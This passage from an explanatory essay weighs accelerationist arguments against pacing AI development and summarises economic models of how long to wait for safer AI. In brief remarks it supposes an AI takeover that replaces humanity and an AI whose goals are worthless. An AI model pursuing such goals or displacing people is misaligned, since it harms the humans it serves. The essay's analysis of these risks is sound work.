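Fast progress also leaves less time to notice problems and fix them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important changes in AI with the time people need to assess each one and respond. If a major new model comes out every four months and new safety rules take two years, six models will arrive before the rules for the first one are ready. The paper adds that a mismatch like this doesn't prove that the safeguards are inadequate, since existing rules may already cover the new models.

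*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two reasons why slower expansion can help. People learn whether a technology is dangerous while few depend on it, and they get time to develop laws and technical fixes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that rapid progress could push governments into hasty measures, including restrictions on AI that are too broad or unenforceable.

Governments can leave room to correct such mistakes by giving new laws and institutions an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, cites Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started renegotiating them after five years and reached permanent ones four years later. Even five years could be too long during an intelligence explosion, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead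 expire after AI has done a set amount of computation.

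## The accelerationist arguments and how they hold up

Extra time to respond to AI helps only if people can get it and would use it well. Accelerationists doubt at least one of these conditions, and most also think the benefits of AI are too large to postpone. They agree on little else. Some expect machines to replace humanity and don't mind, while others mainly want fewer rules for technology companies.

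### Who the accelerationists are

The philosopher Nick Land explains accelerationism through feedback. A thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets warm, so the temperature stays within a narrow range. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) argues that capitalism works the opposite way, because commerce pays for industry, industry expands commerce, and nothing stops the process. In his view, the process serves no human purpose, and humanity is its "temporary host, not its master". Land also thinks change now comes too fast for institutions to make decisions in time.

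Land finds the same idea in Karl Marx, who said in 1848 that he favored free trade because it would hasten the revolution. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing version that would keep technological acceleration but get rid of capitalism. Land dismisses this, arguing that anything able to keep society accelerating is capital. That is true only because he defines capital that way, and it doesn't show that public research programs couldn't sustain acceleration. Benjamin Noys, the critic who named the movement, asked in e-flux (2025) whether accelerationism had since disappeared or mutated.

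Its most visible descendant, effective accelerationism (e/acc), is more optimistic. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as Beff Jezos, helped start it in 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter rearranges itself to capture and release energy. It treats life, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this tendency, and urges people to follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations. It shows no particular preference for biological life, and predicts that minds will need other kinds of bodies to spread to the stars.

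Even if the physics is right, it doesn't show that people should help. A forest fire also turns stored energy into heat very efficiently. One reader of the notes replied with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wants her nutrients for younger living things. According to a comment in the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters answer that anyone who fights the universe will lose, but that is a prediction and doesn't show that the outcome would be good.

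Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the movement's best-known text, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in October 2023. It describes markets and innovation as a "techno-capital machine" that "spirals continuously upward" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). It also calls it "a form of murder" when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back.

The firm still promotes these ideas. In January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation between its two founders. In September the technology executive Ravi Kumar S (2026) opposed pacing in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, though people can oppose a slowdown without being accelerationists. US Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. Much of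 the support in Washington comes from rivalry with China and owes little to Land or Verdon.

Mechanize, the company that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded with Tamay Besiroglu, aims to automate all work. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* lists Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, among the company's backers. Fortune reports that when Besiroglu announced the company, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor, because he had co-founded Epoch AI to study AI's effects on society.

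### Inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order.
2. AI that can do whole jobs would be far more useful than AI that only helps people do them.
3. If some people refuse to build something that useful, others will build it.
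4. So AI will automate all jobs, and people can choose only whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

Independent inventions support the first premise. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so Americans would almost certainly have had telephones without Bell. But this doesn't settle who would own the network or whether the police could listen to calls.

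Luke Drago, who runs an AI startup, replied to the essay section by section in *Technocalvinism*, published by the Cosmos Institute. He argues that people have steered technology before and could now build an AI equivalent of renewable energy, meaning powerful AI that leaves people a central role. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the original essay treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. That ability has grown over time, and a better coordinated civilization could choose its technologies.

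The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer supports Kulveit's argument, since nearly every country gave up useful and profitable chemicals. A determinist can answer that companies soon had substitutes for them, while nothing short of full automation could substitute for a machine that does a whole job. This is the strongest reply because it explains why earlier successes might not carry over to AI.

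*Human agency at stake* discusses a critique by Ilija Lichkovski, who argues that chance events can send technology down different paths. For example, American manufacturers made more electric cars than gasoline ones in 1900, but gasoline cars then dominated for a century. Electric cars are now coming back, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but the century of gasoline cars still had large effects.

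The argument supports the claim that someone will probably build AI that can do most jobs eventually, but it gives much less support to the claim that nobody's choices affect when that AI is built, how it is designed or who owns it.

### Learning by use

One accelerationist argument is that companies should release AI early, while it is still weak, so that people can learn from small failures how to prevent large ones. Developers can't find every fault in the laboratory, and societies rarely prepare for problems they haven't met.

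Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses. A laboratory that runs 10,000 tests has only a 1% chance of seeing it, but if the public uses the system 100 million times a day, the fault will appear about a hundred times on the first day.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues for experimentation by citing Fisher's theorem from biology, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. By the same reasoning, many companies trying different things should find good uses for AI sooner than a regulator with a simple model of a complicated world. This is a good argument for variety but a weaker one for speed, because a few labs racing to build larger versions of the same design don't provide much variety. Evolution also works by killing off failures, which improves a population only if others survive.

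The main objection to the accelerationist arguments is that people need time to learn. In August 2026, *We Should Slow Down* supported pacing AI development because rapid change could strain society's already fragile institutions. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten adds that people can see a nuclear plant being built and have years to understand it, whereas AI spreads quickly and its effects are harder to see.

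Accelerationists can reply that secrecy is worse, because if a lab spends three years improving a model in private, the public experiences the change all at once. This argument supports early release but not fast development. A lab could release every model promptly and take longer to build the next one, which would give people more time to learn from each.

### Past caution was costly

Nuclear power is the accelerationists' favorite example. Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) quotes Andreessen's claim that the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be held back until it is known to be safe, stopped the large-scale use of nuclear power. He calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake" in Western society in his lifetime. Capitalism Magazine's *The Coward's Epistemology* (2026) argues that coal plants killed more people every year than nuclear power has in its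 history, yet regulators obstructed nuclear power and left coal alone. By this reasoning, excessive caution about AI would also kill people, by preserving harms that AI could end.

The criticism of how people judge risk is sound. A regulator who asks only whether a new technology is dangerous, and never whether the old one is worse, will make bad decisions. But it is less clear that caution held nuclear power back. The Australian economist John Quiggin points to costs and competition. By Quiggin's (2023) figures, the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as all existing nuclear capacity. This comparison overstates solar's contribution, because a gigawatt of solar panels produces less than a quarter as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of nuclear. Still, solar grew very quickly after some generous early government support, which makes it a better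 success story for techno-optimists than nuclear power.

Accidents also made people cautious. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US regulators approved no new reactors until 2012, although utilities had already been canceling orders because of rising costs. Another reader argued in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that society won't accept cheap energy if it comes with a few Chernobyls every decade. If so, more care early on might have led to more nuclear power.

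Caution has also saved people. In the early 1960s, a US drug reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Slow Boring's *The techno-optimist's fallacy* argues that technology's enormous overall benefits to people don't mean that every new technology is good for them.

The worst AI outcome could also kill far more people than a reactor accident. If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is eight million deaths. Accelerationists reply that anyone can invent a small probability of disaster and use it to justify banning anything. They are right to demand evidence for the probability, but then the case for or against delay has to rest on evidence about AI rather than on a comparison with nuclear power.

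### More minds

Matthew Barnett has argued for faster AI from total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize the total amount of well-being. On this view it doesn't matter whether a mind is biological. If AI systems can have good lives, and computers can run far more of them than the number of people the Earth can hold, building them sooner could add much more well-being. An AI takeover would also differ from an asteroid impact, because other minds would replace humanity. Andreessen also wants more minds, but human ones, and thinks the human population could grow to 50 billion.

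*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* adds that most of the future's friendships, discoveries and joys will probably happen among digital people. It compares people who care only about the human species to a tribe 12,000 years ago that mistook itself for the whole world.

Nobody knows whether AI can be conscious, or whether its experiences would be good. Suppose eight billion people each have 10 units of well-being, for a total of 80 billion. A trillion AIs with one unit each would add a trillion, more than twelve times the human total. But they would add nothing if they aren't conscious, and would subtract a trillion if their lives are slightly bad, at minus one unit each. The larger the AI population would be, the more important it is to answer these questions before creating it.

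*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that intelligent machines without consciousness are not a worry, because conscious ones should outcompete them. It gives no evidence for this, and nobody knows whether consciousness would help an AI do anything better. An AI's goals also matter, not just its well-being. Paul Christiano distinguishes between an AI that can suffer and an AI whose goals are worth achieving, and a happy AI might still want to turn the galaxy into something worthless.

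By Bostrom's reasoning, a year's delay matters very little to total utilitarians, since one rough estimate puts the loss at about one part in ten billion of the resources civilization could ever reach. Barnett's best reply is that nobody can predict how today's safety work will affect the future over billions of years. If its distant effects are as unpredictable as those of speed, people should compare the near-term effects, which may favor speed. But value lock-in could make the effects of careful early work permanent, and for a total utilitarian, even a small chance of that outweighs the loss from a year's delay.

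### Growth that compounds

The moral case for growth is that richer people can buy better health, education and safety, and that small differences in growth rates compound into very large differences in income. At 2% a year, incomes are 7.2 times as high after a century, and at 3% they are 19.2 times as high. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* argues that growth improves the means of growth, and that this feedback carried humanity through the stone, agricultural and industrial ages. It suggests that AI might bring a fourth age with much faster growth.

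Accelerationists often use this argument for something it doesn't support. A permanently higher growth rate compounds, but an earlier start to the same growth doesn't. Suppose AI will raise growth from 2% to 3% whatever anyone does, and faster development brings that change forward by five years. Incomes are then higher at every later date by a factor of

(1.03 / 1.02)⁵ ≈ 1.05.

That 5% lead is well worth having, but it does not grow over time, so it is still 5% a century later. If growth eventually stops, the lead disappears, for the reasons in Ord's argument about advancements.

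A small yearly risk of catastrophe also compounds, and it can cancel the gains from faster growth. If a policy raises growth from 2% to 3% but adds a 1% yearly chance of losing everything, expected income grows by 1.97% a year (1.03 × 0.99 = 1.0197). That is slightly worse than the original 2%, even before accounting for extra money mattering less to people as they get richer.

Growth doesn't guarantee that most people share in it, either. Keller objects in *Water Above the Ocean* that once governments no longer need their citizens' work, those citizens must rely on the kindness of rulers. Tech Newsday reports that Barnett, asked about automating all labor, told an interviewer that if society becomes much wealthier, "that just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". Total wealth could outweigh lost wages, because owners could pay everyone an income and still be richer than before,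 but the growth argument gives no reason to think they would.

### Whether only the date can change

The inevitability argument is hard to reconcile with the others. Urging people to go faster is pointless if nobody can change the pace of AI, and if people can change it, they may be able to change other things as well. In Andreessen's example, a principle held back nuclear power for decades, which shows that people can hold back a valuable technology.

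Land avoids the contradiction by giving almost no advice. Barnett and colleagues answer it better by arguing that people can change when the outcome arrives but not what it will be. In a passage Keller quotes, they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and say that barriers can only delay it. On this view, it makes sense to hurry because people alive now would get the benefits sooner.

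This is consistent, but it means accelerationists can't take credit for all the benefits of automation while calling all the harms inevitable. If Mechanize brings full automation forward by a month, the world gets one extra month of the benefits and has one less month to prepare.

Changing when a technology arrives can also change the long-term outcome. Suppose AI that can do every job would arrive in 2040, and a reliable way to control it in 2039. If companies speed up only the AI, by three years, it arrives two years before anyone can reliably control it. Both inventions still happen, but the change in order could have permanent effects. The timing of cheap solar power matters for a similar reason, since the carbon dioxide people emit before it arrives stays in the air for centuries.

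Safety research, laws and defenses would all have to speed up as much as AI does for the date to be the only thing that changes. Barnett and colleagues hold that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose, but a gap of even a year or two between AI and these protections could matter a great deal.

### Defensive acceleration

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, as a position between e/acc and a general slowdown. It means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone more power to attack or control others. Examples are vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. D/acc is a form of differential technological development with the added political aim of preventing any company or government from dominating the rest.

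This position includes much of the case for growth and for variety, but not the idea that all acceleration is good. It is hard to apply to AI, because the same model can fix a hospital's software or break into it. Still, money and access can favor defenders. For example, a developer could give hospitals a new model three months before releasing it to the public.

Vitalik Buterin also objects to racing by well-meaning labs. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies build the largest lead they can, pause just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, and use the time gained to make it safe. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep this plan available. It appeals to people who dislike accelerationism but fear that someone worse will win.

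Buterin's objection borrows Alexander's older idea of an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right. Honest debate is asymmetric because good evidence is easier to find for true claims, while violence works just as well for people who are wrong. Racing is like violence in this respect, because every lab can tell itself that it is the good one. If all the labs follow Plan C, they all race and none has much time left for safety.

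Alexander's side can reply that a company that stops alone lets others take the lead. This is a serious problem, and Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his own view. But Plan C depends on a large lead at the end and a correct guess about when to stop, and every rival that follows the same reasoning shrinks that lead.

### Pacing for the sake of speed

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) says he thinks accelerationists should want pacing. A subtitle sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying that people who move carefully get there sooner because they make fewer mistakes. Rao published the essay on September 13, 2026, during a public debate over pacing.

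A simple model shows when the slogan is true. Let v be the speed of progress while work continues, p the yearly chance of a serious accident and d the number of years that work then stops. On average there are 1/p years of work before each stop, so the long-run speed is

v / (1 + p × d).

Suppose full speed gives 10 units of progress a year, with a 20% yearly chance of an accident that stops work for five years. The long-run speed is 10 / (1 + 0.2 × 5) = 5 units a year. Pacing cuts progress to 8 units a year and the chance of an accident to 5%, so the long-run speed is 8 / (1 + 0.05 × 5) = 6.4. With these invented figures, pacing is faster in the long run if the yearly chance of an accident at full speed is above about 11%.

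An accelerationist who accepts the formula can still doubt its inputs. Pacing might not prevent accidents, and governments might not stop AI for five years after one. Nuclear power suggests that long stops do happen. But software is easier to move to another country than a reactor, so a ban in one place might not slow AI much.

A slower pace might also help the companies that call for it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the leading labs may be sincere, but argues that slowing down would give them time to deal with imbalances that their rapid progress has created. That is a reason to examine the rules they propose, though a rule that benefits a company can still be good.

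### If transformative AI does not come soon

Accelerationist arguments fare very differently depending on whether today's investment leads to transformative AI within a few years.

| Argument | If transformative AI comes soon | If it takes decades |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Plausible about arrival, weak about who controls AI | Equally plausible, but less urgent |
| Learning by use | Weak, because new models arrive before people adapt to old ones | Strong |
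| Past caution was costly | Weak, because the worst case is so large | Strong, especially for medical uses |
| More minds | Could matter enormously, for good or ill | Has to wait for AI that might be conscious |
| Compounding growth | Large benefits, which extra risk could cancel | Smaller benefits at much lower risk |

The arguments about learning and caution are strongest if AI is an ordinary technology. A hospital that waits ten years to adopt a good diagnostic tool harms patients, and people can object to that without believing in superintelligence. Growth also matters in this case. Aghion and Bunel estimated AI's contribution to growth at 0.7 percentage points a year over one decade. If AI added that much to 2% growth every year for 50 years, people would end up about 40% richer than without it.

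Part of the dispute over pacing may come from different expectations of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of the 2026 pacing letter want AI to go fast, but that the progress they have in mind, though very fast by historical standards, is "not all that fast". Someone who expects better software and cheaper drugs can reasonably oppose a slowdown that would make sense to someone who expects AI to run its own research next year.

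A collapse in AI investment would not refute accelerationism either. The New Atlantis describes the economist Carlota Perez's theory that major technologies typically go through a financial bubble and a crash before society absorbs them. After a crash, companies would build fewer data centers, but people would keep the existing models and go on learning to use them. Barnett and colleagues could still expect full automation eventually, though anyone who had promised it by a certain date would have to explain the delay.

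## Models of how long to wait for safer AI

Whether to speed up AI development or wait depends on how much risk the benefits of AI are worth and how quickly the risk falls with time. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this decision. Nobody knows the actual risk, so the models can't determine which choice is right, but they show which assumptions favor each choice.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

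Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People choose how many years, T, to run it. If g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction, running the AI for T years multiplies consumption (what people spend on goods and services) by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and consumption then stays at its new level.

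People should keep the AI running as long as another year of it adds more than it costs:

g > δ × v

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's 2023 working paper puts v at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%. A 1% yearly risk is as bad as a 6% cut in consumption, so the AI is worth running, but a 2% risk is as bad as a 12% cut, so people should never switch it on.

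As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop when v reaches 10. Reaching that point could take two years or forty, depending on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

### How fast extra consumption loses its value

Economists use "utility" to mean how good a person's life is, and use a number called risk aversion, γ, to describe how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches a ceiling.

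With logarithmic utility, v rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must therefore grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

With γ = 2, utility in the model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however high consumption rises. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. People should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

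Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". A second version of the model avoids them by calculating the largest one-time risk worth taking for permanently faster growth. It assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. The table also covers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
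|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth, because most of the improvement in people's lives comes from the first few doublings of wealth. Jones finds the results for logarithmic utility (γ = 1) unappealing, since they imply that almost any chance of extinction is worth taking for enough money. Much of economics also uses values of γ above 1.

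Poorer people have more to gain from growth. For someone with half the average American's consumption and a γ of 2, v is 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, so a yearly risk of 2% is only as bad as a 5% cut in consumption. This person should therefore accept an AI that the average American should refuse.

### What longer lives are worth

The last two columns of the table show that people should accept far more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Those added years directly offset the years that extinction would take, whereas extra money is worth less to people as they get richer.

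Most of the increase comes from longer lives. The model gives each future year 2% less weight than the year before, 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying. A life is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 weighted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. Even if AI made nobody richer, people should accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or about 25%, in return for the longer lives.

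Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones repeats the infinite-wealth case with much less discounting. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does. The increase occurs because the birth rate stays constant while fewer people die, so the population is larger in every later year, and the planner now gives those years almost full weight. If the same number of people were born every year instead, doubling their lifespans would justify a risk of at most 50%.

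These figures assume that people must take the risk now or give up the longer lives forever. If they could have the same lives at a lower risk thirty years later, caring about the future would be a reason to wait.

### Adding the option to pause

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's model by letting people pause before they deploy the AI and by assuming that the economy grows by 2% a year without it. That growth makes the AI less necessary. In one near-logarithmic case, it alone cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

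Houlden first tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps most of its value and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, but in other cases it lowers that value by around 0.4% because people get the benefits of growth later.

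In the next calculation, people choose the length of the pause. If the risk falls by about 10% for each year of pausing, a five-year pause reduces it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause reduces it to 0.27%. Houlden originally found that any pause required rapid safety progress and either a low discount rate or a slowly declining value of consumption.

In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. The code had found a local optimum, the best choice among similar ones, rather than the best overall. This kind of error can easily hide a useful pause, because a short pause may do more harm than good even when a longer one is worthwhile. A program that starts from no pause and tries only small changes will then stay there. The corrected code finds that pausing is best in cases the original table missed, so the original results understated the case for pausing in this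 model.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse aging. Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, unlike in his paper "Astronomical Waste", which gives the most weight to the long-run future.

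In the simplest case people have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a failure risk of x, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, the highest acceptable risk would be 67%.

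This calculation compares launching now with never launching. It doesn't imply that people should launch at a 96% risk, because waiting for safer AI may be better. It also treats a 96% chance that everyone dies as no worse than killing 96% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Many people would object to one of these more strongly than the other. Jones makes a similar point, and notes that treating extinction as a special kind of loss could justify more caution.

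### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, the risk from AI falls as safety work continues, while people keep dying of other causes. As a simplified example that ignores the value of life before launch, suppose 2.5% of people die each year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year. A person benefits only if they live until the launch and then survive it.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of living until launch | Chance of benefiting |
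|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 36% | 93% | 59.0% |
| 6 | 27% | 86% | 63.2% |
| 9 | 19% | 80% | 64.4% |
| 12 | 14% | 74% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 6% | 61% | 57.0% |

At first, waiting is clearly worthwhile. A year's delay cuts the risk by five percentage points, and the 2.5% of people who die during it had only about an even chance of benefiting anyway. Later the risk falls by less each year, and the people who die have lost a better chance. If p is the current risk, the gain and the loss are equal when

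0.1 × p = 0.025 × (1 − p),

so p = 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.1), or 20%. Starting from 50%, the risk reaches this level after nearly nine years.

For the same inputs, the table of best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 9.4 years. Part of the gap is rounding. A fall of a tenth each year is a continuous rate of 10.5%, not 10%, which lowers the target risk to 19.2% and lengthens the wait to 9.1 years. The rest comes from the value of life before launch. People who wait also live through the waiting years, so delay costs slightly less than the example assumes. Bostrom's full formula includes this:

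t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

The starting risk p₀ is 0.5, r is the rate at which risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch. The resulting wait is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is 18.6%.

One entry in Bostrom's table appears to be a misprint. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

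The exact launch date matters fairly little. In the example, launching after six or twelve years instead of nine lowers the chance of benefiting by about one percentage point, whereas launching immediately lowers it by 14 points.

### Who gains from waiting

The simplified rule also shows why people could reasonably disagree about timing. For someone with a yearly death rate m, if the risk from AI falls at a rate r, waiting pays until that risk reaches

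m / (m + r).

A seriously ill person with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a risk of 0.1/0.2 = 50%, so they have no reason to wait in this example. Someone whose annual chance of dying stays at 1% should wait until the risk is about 9%, which takes 16 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually favor an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

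The argument weakens if a very long life isn't worth much more than an ordinary one. Bostrom considers the view that years of life beyond about 70 add little value. On that view, young people have more to lose from an early launch, and the best date is significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people undervalue extra years because they imagine spending them in poor health. In one study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. This shows that old people value the time they have left, but it is weak evidence about the value of a thousand extra years.

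### Discounting and diminishing returns

Bostrom also tests what happens if people care less about years further in the future. A discount rate of 3% changes some waiting times only modestly, but it has a much larger effect on the simplest case, where the choice is to launch immediately or never. It shrinks the 1,400 years after launch to the equivalent of about 33 years, and the 40 years without AI to about 18. The highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch then falls from 97% to 44%.

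For a starting risk of 50%, the best delays are:

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an early launch, because fast progress soon makes AI safe and slow progress gives people little reason to wait. Discounting changes the results most when progress is slow, because it reduces the weight of distant benefits but barely reduces the weight of immediate extinction.

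If life after launch would also be twice as good, the delay drops from 11.3 years to 6.7 when the risk falls by 10% a year. Bostrom then accounts for extra years mattering less in a life that is already long. Few people would bet their remaining years on a coin toss that either doubled them or killed them at once. This adjustment lengthens the delay to 8.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 21%.

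Bostrom's model favors accepting more risk than most of Jones's cases do, mainly because it assumes much longer lives. Jones assumes the death rate halves, while Bostrom assumes it falls by a factor of 35.

### Fast to build, slow to deploy

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the system they need to make safe. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into phases with different rates of progress. The last column below shows how a starting risk of 50% changes in one of the scenarios.

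| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| First months with the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 27% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| Later work | 5 years | 5% | 16% |

Here the best pause after AGI arrives lasts 1.3 years, as long as the two fast phases. During the pause, the risk falls from 39% to 20%, while about 3% of people die of other causes. Another year of pausing would lower the risk by only one more percentage point.

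If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, in this scenario they should build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch at a risk of 26% instead of 20%, but they would avoid five more years of waiting, during which about 12% of people would die. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach the capability quickly and then be prepared to slow down before full deployment.

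Slowing down at that point also gives researchers time to test the system. In another version of the model, riskier systems fail safety tests more often, and people decide after each test whether to launch or keep working. Averaged over starting risks from 1% to 99%, testing in the scenario above lengthens the pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk from 20% to 17%. In other scenarios testing shortens the pause, because good results let people stop waiting.

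The advice depends on a late pause happening, so it has the same weakness as Plan C. Bostrom says the leading developer's advantage is only a few months, which is less than the recommended 1.3 years. The policies that might make rivals stop too have their own drawbacks.

A late pause can be better or worse than an early one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge that may lose its value as AI becomes more capable. Delaying a pause helps if stronger models make safety research more productive and if knowledge gained earlier would have become outdated. But delay leaves people less protected in the meantime, and the pause itself can be dangerous if they already have a very capable system when it begins.

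### Growth as a way out of danger

Jones and Bostrom mostly treat AI as the source of extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the risk from technology as a whole and argue that faster growth can both shorten a dangerous period and make people rich enough to pay for more safety.

The December 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner shows how the second effect works. A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential output that people consume, with the rest spent or given up for safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to

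A^α × x^β.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x falls by half. The risk then falls to 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of its old level, even though the new technology is more dangerous.

At first people are too poor to want to give up consumption for safety, so they consume everything and the risk rises. Once they are rich enough, they give up more and more consumption for safety, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have found a similar pattern in some kinds of pollution. In an illustrative simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, rises for about another 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

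The optimistic result rests on several assumptions:

- Dangerous and protective technologies speed up together.
- People can buy enough safety, which in the formula means that β is larger than α. Otherwise even a rich society can't lower the risk without consuming less.
- Extra consumption loses value quickly, with γ above 1. If γ is 1 or less, people in the model never spend enough on safety, and a catastrophe eventually happens.
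- Governments respond to the danger at least roughly as well as an ideal planner would.
- Much of the risk comes from living with dangerous technology, not from the process of inventing it.

The third assumption has the opposite effect in Jones's model, where a high γ makes people refuse a risky AI because they don't need the extra money. In this model, a high γ makes growth safer because rich people would rather buy protection than more goods.

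The last assumption matters most for AI, because hurrying does not reliably reduce the risk from new inventions. Stopping permanently could avoid that risk but would leave people facing existing dangers.

In the simulation, a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. If the jump also added slightly more than a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, that risk would cancel the gain. This calculation covers only one set of inputs, but it shows that even a small risk from the transition to advanced AI could outweigh the benefit of getting past other dangers sooner.

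In the December 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches the rate that minimizes total risk. Above that rate, faster growth makes people richer but less safe. The safest rate could be positive and still be lower than the rate at which AI is advancing, so 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, goes too far in taking the paper to mean that caution should never involve slowing down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say their argument is no reason to leave risky technologies unregulated, because strict safety policy is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model.

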